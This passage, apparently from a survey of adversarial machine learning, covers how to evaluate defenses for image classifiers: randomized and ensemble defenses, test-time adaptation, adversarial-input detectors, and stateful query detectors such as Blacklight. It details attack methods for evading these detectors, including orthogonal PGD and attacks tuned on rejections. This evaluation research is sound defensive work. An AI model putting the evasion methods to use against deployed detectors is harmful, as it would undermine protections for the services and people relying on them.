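The number of draws an attack needs to average over varies widely. In tests of a randomized defense, *DRIFT* (2025) reports that going from 5 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by 5.8 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws lowered it by 6.3 points, so even 20 may have been too few. For the transfer attack in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), 5 draws worked much better than one, and 10 added little. Some randomized defenses can be broken without averaging. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that ordinary PGD defeated a defense that chose randomly among several networks, because networks with the same design shared the same weaknesses.

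### Random resizing, activation pruning and BaRT

One of the ICLR 2018 defenses resized each picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of these combinations and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They called an attack on many more combinations "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by sampling a few combinations at each step of their attack.

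Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero and scales up the rest. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over 10 random draws at each step and fixed a division by numbers close to zero. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms) applies several transformations, such as JPEG compression, swirling and zooming, in a random order and at random strengths. Its designers attacked it using EOT and BPDA, with small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations, and reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defenses. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense, since the original code wasn't public, and tested it on ten ImageNet classes at 16/255. Accuracy was 52.3% when the attack used the imitation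 networks, 36.5% when it treated each transformation as leaving the image unchanged, and 25.2% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed.

The imitation networks were a poor substitute because each output pixel depended only on input pixels within about 11 positions. They couldn't imitate cropping, which moves pixels much farther across a 224-pixel image. Their errors also built up over several transformations.

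Sitawarin and colleagues then tuned their own version, using only transformations with usable gradients, to make it as robust as they could.

| Attack | Ten ImageNet classes, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Standard EOT attack | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

The new attack averages the logits over the draws before computing a margin loss, gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and uses momentum to smooth out noise between steps. Momentum alone reduced accuracy on the ImageNet classes to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum reduced it to 51%. One reason AutoAttack did badly is that it usually stops once the model misclassifies a picture. With a randomized model, that error may be due to chance, and the model may classify the same picture correctly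 on the next draw.

Adversarial training raised the defense's accuracy under attack to only 8.7% on the ImageNet classes and 41.3% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training without the random transformations reached 37.1% and 45.3%. The new attack needed more than 1,000 steps to level off, so the 50 steps used in training were probably too few.

### What repeated tries do to a random defense

If a randomized defense misclassifies an image 5% of the time, an attacker who submits it 50 times gets at least one error with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. A deterministic model would give the same answer every time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this effect of repeated queries the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). They compare each randomized defense with a copy that uses the same random draws for every query.

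Suppose a randomized model and a fixed copy of it each classify 100 pictures. The fixed copy gets the same 95 or so right every time, while the randomized model has a 95% chance of getting each picture right on each try. Both get about 95 right on the first try, but after 50 tries the randomized model has answered correctly every time on only about 8 pictures. A randomized model could also average 95% by always getting the same 95 pictures right, in which case repeated tries don't help the attacker. Testers therefore need the error rate for each picture as well as the average.

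Evaluators also need to state what counts as a successful attack. If an altered picture fools a model 60% of the time, an attacker with ten tries will almost certainly succeed at least once, but has only a 0.6% chance of succeeding all ten times. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on random resizing as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten, and they still reduced its accuracy to 0%. Under the same rule, accuracy with activation pruning fell below 10%.

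### Randomized smoothing has a proof

Lucas and colleagues tested how repeated submissions of the same input affect randomized smoothing, a defense that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed in 2019. The defense adds different random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. It can return no prediction if the vote is too close. The random version was less robust to repeated submissions than a deterministic version at every number of copies tested, including the 100 used in the original work.

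Unlike the other randomized defenses, randomized smoothing comes with a proof that small changes to an image can't change the prediction. A small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so a class with a large enough lead in the vote over those copies must still win. The defender can only estimate that lead from a sample, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. The guarantee also requires fresh noise, because an attacker who knows the fixed noise can tailor a change to those copies. PGD did about equally well against fixed and fresh noise once the defense used at least five copies, but this result doesn't extend the guarantee to fixed noise.

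Lucas and colleagues conclude that randomness adds little robustness and that designers should avoid it where possible, though they acknowledge that it can help against black-box attackers who rely on queries. Their evidence is less clear for DiffPure, which had 67% accuracy under attack with fixed noise and 88% with fresh noise. They emphasize that most of the robustness remained when the noise was fixed. But later attacks with exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 46%, so noise hindering a weak attack may account for much of the 21-point difference.

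Their advice to test a deterministic copy as well is sound, because fixing the noise makes the attack easier to check. A tester can then search a grid of points in a slice of one to six dimensions around an image and see whether PGD finds the same errors. On an ordinary network, a single PGD run in each slice found 92% of the images that any method had shown to be vulnerable. On k-Winners-Take-All, it found only 63%, while the grid search found 95%.

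### Combining weak defenses

An ensemble defense combines several models or checks, in the hope that no single change can fool them all. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three such combinations:

- **Feature squeezing** compares the model's answers on the original picture, a copy with fewer colors and a smoothed copy. It rejects the input if they differ too much.
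- **Specialists** are networks trained on subsets of the classes that vote alongside a general classifier.
- **Three detectors** that other researchers had designed separately reject an input if any of them finds it suspicious.

The table gives the average ℓ2 change the attacks needed.

| Defense | Data | No defense | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
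| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded on every image tested. On CIFAR-10, fooling the full feature-squeezing system seemed to take a smaller change than fooling color reduction alone. But an image that fools the full system must nearly always fool the classifier after color reduction too, so the attack on color reduction alone was probably far from optimal.

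He et al. attribute the small gains to transfer between detectors. Images designed to evade one of the three detectors evaded another up to 96% of the time, though the rate was as low as 18% for some pairs. Combining defenses did force the attacker to change the images more, and the distortion of 0.601 is slightly above the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, but He et al. still considered the changes imperceptible.

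### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) found that after an attack on a network's last layer, most earlier layers still recognized the original object. They then built an ensemble from a single network. It receives noisy copies of an image at four resolutions, and small added classifiers make predictions from its inner layers.

A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. For each class, it then returns the median or third-highest score across the layers instead of the average. Suppose three layers score "cat" and "dog" as (5, 3), (4, 1) and (2, 20), and an attack has fooled the third. Averaging gives 3.7 for "cat" and 8 for "dog", so it predicts "dog". After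 CrossMax's subtractions, the pairs are (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−18, 0). The medians are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so CrossMax predicts "cat".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their system, without adversarial training, reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack's version for randomized models, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these accuracies to 78% and 51%, which would have been records. The CIFAR-10 figures came from testing three combined copies of the system on 128 images, a sample small enough to give the 72% a margin of error of about 8 points.

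Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes. Fixing the random draws removed most of them, but a dip that could trap an attack remained. CrossMax also masked gradients. Each class's score depends on only a few layers at a time, and altering the image can change which ones. The designers had seen this as an advantage because the attacker's target kept changing. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average was the main step in the attack that left 11.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same approach reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.9% to 13.8%. In a test on 32 images, averaging more than 100 draws brought no consistent gain.

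*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) replied to the first version of this evaluation, which had reported near-zero accuracy because of a bug that Fort found. He measured changes of 30.5/255 after four rounds of that attack, and 20 rounds could have reached 160/255. Under his own attack, which stayed within 8/255, a stronger model that used all 54 layers kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a result he called preliminary.

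His objection to the original attack was correct. The corrected evaluation doesn't directly test the larger models behind the main claims, and the designers had not released those models. But a figure near 20% would still be less than half what they had claimed for CIFAR-100.

Fort also argued that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, he showed two altered pictures with a short list of possible labels, and the audience mostly chose the attacker's label. Two pictures are weak evidence, and the short list may have influenced the answers. Zhang and colleagues found recognizable features of the new class in only some of their altered pictures.

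### Defenses that adapt to each input

A test-time adaptive defense runs an optimization for each query, changing the input, the network's parameters or its internal values before producing an output, whereas a static network applies the same calculation to every input. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine of these defenses on CIFAR-10 and compared each with the static network it was built on. The perturbation budget was 8/255, except for activation control, where it was 2/255.

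| Defense | Running time compared with the static network | Earlier figure | New attack | Static network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential-equation layer (Kang et al.) | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Activation control (Chen et al.) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Counterattack on all classes (Wu et al.) | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary (Alfarra et al.) | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
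| Self-supervised purification (Shi et al.) | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Discriminator-guided repair (Qian et al.) | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-purifier (Hwang et al.) | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purification (Mao et al.) | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Score-based purification (Yoon et al.) | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

None of the five defenses built on an adversarially trained network made it more robust. Four appeared to make it slightly less robust, but with about 1,000 test images, only AID-purifier's 5.5-point loss is large enough to be convincing. Yoon and colleagues' purifier made an undefended network more robust, though less than adversarial training usually does.

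The anti-adversary defense changes each input to make the model more confident in the label it already prefers. This almost never changes the label, so it almost never corrects a mistake, but it flattens the loss that attackers try to increase. An attack that used only the final labels reduced both the defended and static networks to 66.6% accuracy.

Several of the original tests ran AutoAttack on the static network and transferred its output to the full defense. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so these tests mostly used unaltered images. The differential-equation layer had 60.9% accuracy in this kind of test. Its accuracy fell to 52.2% when the highest-loss version of each image was transferred instead, even if that version hadn't fooled the static network.

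The successful attack on Shi and colleagues' purifier averaged gradients over the intermediate images the purifier produced as well as the final one. The original test of Yoon and colleagues' purifier used BPDA, although exact gradients were available. Croce and colleagues used exact gradients, with 10 steps and 200 random draws per step.

### A procedure for testing these defenses

The following steps combine Croce and colleagues' recommendations with practices from the other evaluations:

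1. Measure the static network's robustness with the same images and budget, then transfer the highest-loss pictures from it to the full defense.
2. Fix the random draws and attack the deterministic copy. If the attack still fails, look for another cause, such as a voting rule that masks gradients.
3. Attack the full defense using exact gradients where possible. Otherwise, try several BPDA substitutes, including one that uses the intermediate results of any optimization loop.
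4. Run black-box attacks on both the defense and the static network, including one that sees only labels.
5. Restore the randomness, then double the number of draws and the number of steps separately until accuracy stops falling.
6. Save the altered pictures and classify each at least ten times with fresh draws. Report the average accuracy, the variation between runs and the accuracy after a stated number of tries. Give the uncertainty from the choice of images separately. Zhang and colleagues' 11.3% varied by 2.5 points between runs, but using only 100 images adds a margin of error of about 6 points.
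7. Report the number of gradient computations per image and the defense's running time compared with the static network. A defense that takes 400 times as long to answer should be clearly more robust than an adversarially trained network that answers in one pass.

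## Testing detectors of adversarial inputs and of suspicious queries

A designer who can't make a model classify attacked inputs correctly can try to reject them instead. A detector gives each input a suspicion score and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. The attacker then has to both fool the classifier and stay below the threshold. Some detectors check a series of queries instead of a single input. These can only catch attackers who need to query the model to find an adversarial example.

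Detectors that examine one input at a time look for a difference between ordinary and attacked pictures. Some use pixel statistics, such as how much neighboring pixels differ. Others read the values in a network's hidden layers and check whether they are typical of the predicted class. Others blur the picture or switch off random neurons, and reject the input if the model's answer changes. The designer can set a threshold by hand or train a second network to tell the two kinds of picture apart.

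### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- **Zero knowledge.** The attacker doesn't know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
- **Limited knowledge.** The attacker knows how the designer trained the detector but doesn't have its parameters, so the attacker trains a copy on other data and transfers the results.
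- **Perfect knowledge.** The attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against attackers who didn't know a detector was in use. One of them, by Metzen and colleagues, takes the outputs of a network's hidden layers as its input. It caught 99% of the examples made with FGSM and another simple attack. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% but also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

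Attackers with perfect knowledge got past all ten. The table shows the average ℓ2 change they needed to reach a chosen wrong label.

| Detector | Data | No detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial inputs | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Typicality of hidden-layer values | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
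| Random removal of neurons | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Random removal of neurons | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Carlini and Wagner considered the detector that randomly removes neurons the only one they had not completely broken. They still called the changes to CIFAR-10 images that evaded it imperceptible. Those changes had an ℓ2 size of 1.1, more than twice the usual budget of 0.5, so a test limited to 0.5 would have counted many of these attacks as failures.

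Attackers with limited knowledge did nearly as well. When the defense randomly removed neurons, 90% of the adversarial MNIST examples computed on a copy of the system also worked on the real one, and 98% did when the attacker made the changes 15% larger.

Some detectors relied on quirks of the data. Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis, which describes each picture as a mixture of patterns and ranks the patterns by how much they vary across the dataset. Attacked digits contained more of the lowest-ranked patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST and which attacks tend to brighten slightly. An attacker can leave the border alone, and on CIFAR-10 attacked pictures showed no detectable difference from the originals in these patterns. The detector based on typical hidden-layer values also failed on CIFAR-10, where 80%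 of attacked pictures looked more typical than the originals.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

To attack a classifier and a detection network together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single classifier G with one extra class, "adversarial". Write Z(x)ᵢ for the logit of class i, N for the number of classes and D(x) for the detector's output, which is positive when it rejects the input. Then

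G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for the extra class

Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 12. If D(x) is 0.5, the extra class has a logit of 18, so G outputs that class and the system rejects the input. If D(x) is −0.5, the extra class has a logit of 6, so G outputs an ordinary class. An attack that makes G output a wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector.

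The same construction did poorly against a detector that randomly removes neurons and measures how much the model's probabilities vary. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks. Probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude, which makes it hard to balance the loss against the size of the change to the input. Carlini and Wagner instead fixed several random choices of neurons to remove and averaged the attack loss over the resulting networks. If all of these networks give the same wrong label, there is no disagreement to detect. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

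A common alternative is to add the two goals together and minimize

L(x′) + λD(x′)

where L is small when the classifier gives the target label and λ sets how much the detector counts. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often fails. If λ is too large, the attack keeps lowering a suspicion score that is already low enough while the classifier still gives the correct label. If λ is too small, the attack makes the wrong label ever more confident and the detector catches it. They call this "perturbation waste". The right value of λ may also change during the attack, so no fixed value may work.

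Their selective attack works on one goal at a time. At each step, it lowers L if the classifier doesn't yet give the target label, and D if it does. But a step toward one goal can undo progress on the other. The orthogonal version prevents this by removing the part of the step that affects the other goal:

a′ = a − (a·b / b·b) b

Here a is the direction that most helps the current goal, and b is the one that most helps the other goal. Suppose there are two pixels, with a = (3, 1) for fooling the classifier and b = (−1, 1) for evading the detector. Because a·b = −2, a step along a makes detection more likely. The corrected direction is a′ = (2, 2). Since a′·b = 0, a small step along a′ leaves the suspicion score almost unchanged, and it still helps fool the classifier.

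Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had broken before. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector accepted the picture. The table shows results for the better of their two attacks, with ℓ∞ budgets on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last column, the detector is allowed to reject half of all ordinary pictures, which is an unrealistic advantage.

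| Detector | Original test, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 0.031, 5% | ε = 0.031, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis (pixel statistics) | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

The steganalysis result is less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that defense and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network. Orthogonal steps also aren't always best, since the orthogonal attack succeeded 37.4% of the time against Dense Layer Analysis at 0.01, compared with 83% for the selective attack. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method without adapting it to the defense.

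Designers now often include the detector in the attack. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking every detector directly, and *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes training the detector on attacks aimed at it. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that its hidden-layer detector kept only 20.7% to 23.4% robust accuracy under a white-box attack on both parts. The attack in *USAD* (2026) maximizes the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, with fixed weights on the two terms, so it could waste its budget in the way Bryniarski and colleagues describe.

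### Why a detector needs a stated false-positive rate

A detector that rejects every input catches every attack, so a detection rate is meaningless without the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs that the detector rejects. Suppose a service receives 100,000 pictures, of which 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. Its detection rate is 95%, but it could also be rejecting any number of the 99,900 ordinary pictures.

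| False-positive rate | Ordinary pictures rejected | Share of rejected pictures that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |

Raising a detector's threshold for rejecting inputs would reject fewer ordinary pictures but let more attacks through. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors using an extra class or a separate network had to reject 40% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures to catch 70% of attacks. They recommend reporting, at a minimum, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

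Many papers report the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate (AUROC). This figure averages over all thresholds, including ones that no service could use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors of language-model jailbreaks at false positive rates of 5% and 1%, but only on published prompts that nobody had adapted to evade them.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

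Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier robust at ε/2, although the classifier would be extremely slow. A detector is robust on a picture if it accepts the original with the correct label and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. The result casts doubt on the common assumption among researchers that detecting adversarial examples is easier than classifying them correctly.

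The classifier handles an input like this:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all pictures within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return that picture's label.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust at 8/255 and an attacker changes a picture by up to 4/255. If the detector accepts the altered picture, its label is correct. If the detector rejects it, the search will find an accepted picture within 4/255 of it, because the original picture qualifies. The search may find a different picture, but that picture is still within 8/255 of the original. The classifier labels every accepted picture within that distance correctly, so its answer is right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

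Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any input within ε/2 of a picture that the classifier labels differently. This detector is robust at ε, but it also rejects ordinary pictures on which the classifier isn't robust.

Readers can use the result to quickly check a detector's claim against the robust accuracy of the best classifiers at half the distance. If a paper doesn't report robust accuracy, Tramèr subtracts the classifier's ordinary error rate, the false-positive rate and the share of missed attacks from 100%. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector reported 5% ordinary error, 20% false positives and 19% missed attacks at an ℓ2 distance of 4, which implies at least 56% robust accuracy. If that were correct, the proof implies that a classifier with the same robust accuracy exists at a distance of 2, where the best classifier Tramèr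 knew of reached 10%.

| CIFAR-10 detector | Distance claimed | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram et al. | 4.0 (ℓ2) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Miller et al. | 2.9 (ℓ2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Ma and Liu | 4/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth et al. (The Odds are Odd) | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 66% | 79% |

Tramèr checked 14 detectors and found that the results for 12 of them, if read as claims about the worst case, implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. None of the papers reported such a breakthrough, and most had tested only fixed attacks. If their results were not meant as worst-case claims, they offer no evidence about attackers who adapt.

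The Odds are Odd passes this plausibility check, but it was still among the 13 defenses broken in 2020, when its detection rate fell to 0%.

The main objection is that the classifier in the proof is impractical, because searching every picture within ε/2 is far beyond any computer. A good detector could therefore exist even if no practical classifier matched it. Tramèr concedes this but argues that a lack of training data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit today's robust classifiers. Certified defenses fit the proof well. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. Tramèr considers certified defenses a weaker test, though, because extra computation clearly helps with certification.

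### Detecting the search instead of the result

An attacker without access to the model's gradients has to learn from its answers. A score-based attack reads the probabilities the model returns. NES, for example, adds small random changes uᵢ to a picture x and estimates the gradient as

(1/σn) Σᵢ L(f(x + σuᵢ), y) uᵢ

where σ is the size of the changes and n is how many it tries. Changes that raise the loss more get more weight. A decision-based attack sees only the winning label. HopSkipJump starts from a picture that already has the wrong label and moves toward the original until it reaches the decision boundary. It then tests random points nearby to see which ones keep the wrong label, uses them to choose a direction, takes a step and repeats. Both methods send hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users rarely do.

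*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defense that keeps a record of each user's queries. A neural network turns every picture into a short list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. If a new query is too close on average to the 50 most similar earlier ones, the service cancels the account and clears its query history. Chen and colleagues set the distance threshold to flag 0.1% of the training pictures.

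On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, a label-only version of NES needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries, the fastest possible rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries.

Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own defense with "query blinding", which disguises each query by changing it in a way that shouldn't affect the label, such as brightening the picture. The most effective version used a neural network trained to produce different-looking pictures with the same label. With it, NES succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections per success, so an attacker would need about 97 accounts for each success.

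Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that attackers can create accounts cheaply. Their defense compares each query with those from all users and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning accounts. It works like this:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear.
2. Slide a window along the values, and turn each run of 20 or 50 values into a hash, a number that looks random and depends on a secret.
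3. Keep 50 of these hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. Reject the query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one.

A small change to a picture alters only some of the hashes, and the attacker can't predict which ones the system keeps. Blacklight detected most attacks within seven queries, and none of the five attacks tested succeeded within 100,000 queries. Li and colleagues also tried adding noise, rotating the pictures, taking larger steps and waiting for the stored fingerprints to be deleted each day. Waiting worked, but the fastest attack would have taken about three years.

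### How rejections helped the attacker

In the waiting test, the attacker responded to a rejection only by pausing until the next reset. But an attacker can also learn from each rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used this information to tune existing attacks. Their method first sends queries with different amounts of noise and uses binary search to find the smallest amount that the defense usually accepts. It then runs the attack with that much noise and replaces any rejected query with a new random one. It tunes the step size and the search for the decision boundary in the same way.

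The unmodified attacks never succeeded against Blacklight. The table shows the success rates of the tuned versions on 100 images, with the average number of queries per success in parentheses.

| Attack | What it reads | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square Attack | Scores | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
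| QEBA | Labels | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | Labels | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA had to produce a chosen wrong label, while the other attacks could produce any wrong label. At least one attack also succeeded 99% or more of the time against each of two other defenses that reject similar queries.

Standard attacks beat the account-banning defense by Chen and colleagues without any tuning, succeeding at least 98% of the time with between 2 and 21 accounts. The detector still needed about 50 queries to catch each account, but newer attacks needed far fewer queries in total than earlier ones. HopSkipJump, for example, needed 1,063.

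Stricter settings helped Blacklight only a little. Raising its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased false positives from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When Blacklight was combined with another stateful defense, Square Attack succeeded 95% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries stateful defenses can detect, and studies how these limits relate to false positives.

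*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a randomized label-only attack that Blacklight never detected on ImageNet, though it detected competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that similarity checks may flag harmless series of pictures, such as stills from a security camera. Measuring the false-positive rate on unrelated photographs would not reveal this problem.

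### Hiding or distorting the answers

A service can also add noise to its scores or return misleading ones. Noise slows a score-based attack, but the attacker can average it out, as with other randomized defenses, and can also make larger changes to the picture so that the loss changes more. Suppose a small change to the picture raises the loss by 0.001, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.01. To tell whether the loss rose or fell with 99% accuracy, the attacker has to average about 1,000 pairs of answers. If the change to the picture is ten times larger and the loss rises in proportion, about 10 pairs are enough. A test with the attack's default settings would therefore overestimate the protection.

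A service that distorts its scores but keeps the winning label can't stop decision-based attacks, which read only the label. These attacks don't always need more queries than score-based ones. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, Li and colleagues measured a median of 957 queries for HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, and 1,961 for NES, which used scores, although the two attacks had different distance limits. An evaluation of distorted scores should include a strong decision-based attack and a score-based attack tuned for the noise.

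The service could also return random labels when it suspects an attack, instead of revealing that it has rejected the query. Feng and colleagues argue that an attacker could recognize such answers from their distribution, though they don't test this. They also point out that someone who sends the same ordinary picture twice could trigger the defense and get a wrong label.

### What a higher query cost is worth

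Online image services charge about $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. Feng and colleagues estimate that Blacklight raised the number of queries in a NES attack on CIFAR-10 from about 900 to about 1,500, which adds less than a dollar to the attack's cost. The largest cost increase they found was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

Chen and colleagues had estimated a much larger increase in attack cost for their defense, from $20 to about $1,500. They assumed that the service stores each user's last 10,000 queries and that the attacker sends 10,000 unrelated pictures to clear them before each of the 97 detections. By the same calculation, an attack that triggers only 20 detections, roughly the number HopSkipJump later triggered, would cost about $300. Like robust accuracy, such an estimate depends on the best attack known at the time.

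An extra $18 might deter a spammer who earns a few cents per message, but not someone who needs only one picture to commit a large fraud. The attacker may also be able to reuse a successful picture without searching again.

Stateful defenses can't detect a transfer attack, because the attacker makes the altered picture using another model and may send only the finished picture to the target. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with adversarial training on examples from other models. This lowered the error rate under one transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. Stateful defenses also can't stop a test set attack, in which the attacker sends unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. This takes only about 13 pictures on average against Chen and colleagues' undefended classifier.

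## Testing defenses for malware, text and graphs

An attacker can change each pixel of an image independently and still have an image. Programs, text and graphs are harder to alter. Changing one byte of a program may stop it from running, a word can't be adjusted by a small numerical amount, and a link between two people in a social network either exists or doesn't. Anyone testing a defense in these fields has to decide which changes an attacker can make in practice, then check that the altered input still serves its purpose.

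### Feature space and problem space

A malware detector usually converts a program into a list of numbers called features. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, records which of thousands of items an app contains, such as permissions, web addresses and calls to system functions. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of possible lists the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. A feature-space attack edits the list directly, while a problem-space attack changes the program, and the detector then extracts the features as usual. An attacker generally can't work backward from a list to a program, because many programs share the same list and some lists match no program at all.

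Suppose a detector gives an app 2 points for having permission to send text messages and 1 point for calling the function that sends them. It then subtracts 1.5 and flags the app if the result is positive. A malicious app that secretly sends messages has both features and scores 1.5. A feature-space attack sets the permission feature to 0, the score drops to −0.5, and the tester records a success. But Android blocks the call if the app lacks the permission, so no working version of this malware has the call without the permission.

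An attacker who has to produce a real app might instead add harmless code with a feature worth −2, which would also bring the score to −0.5. But if the new code needs another component worth +1, the score is 0.5 and the detector still catches the app. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. They are hard to predict, so the attacker has to build the app and test it.

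The designer of a problem-space attack should state four constraints:

| Constraint | What it specifies | Example for an app |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Which changes the attacker can make | Adding code but not removing any |
| Preserved semantics | What must stay the same, according to stated tests | The app still does what its author intended |
| Plausibility | What makes the result look genuine to a person | The app resembles a real one on inspection |
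| Robustness to preprocessing | Which simple cleaning steps must not undo the attack | The changes survive a tool that deletes unused code |

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack can exist only if there is also a feature-space attack that satisfies the constraints real objects place on features. A detector that resisted every such feature-space attack would therefore be secure against problem-space attacks. But tests often limit how many features may change, and a malware author has no reason to respect that limit. Feature-space tests may therefore miss real programs that change too many features. They may also count impossible programs as attacks.

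### Realizable attacks on malware detectors

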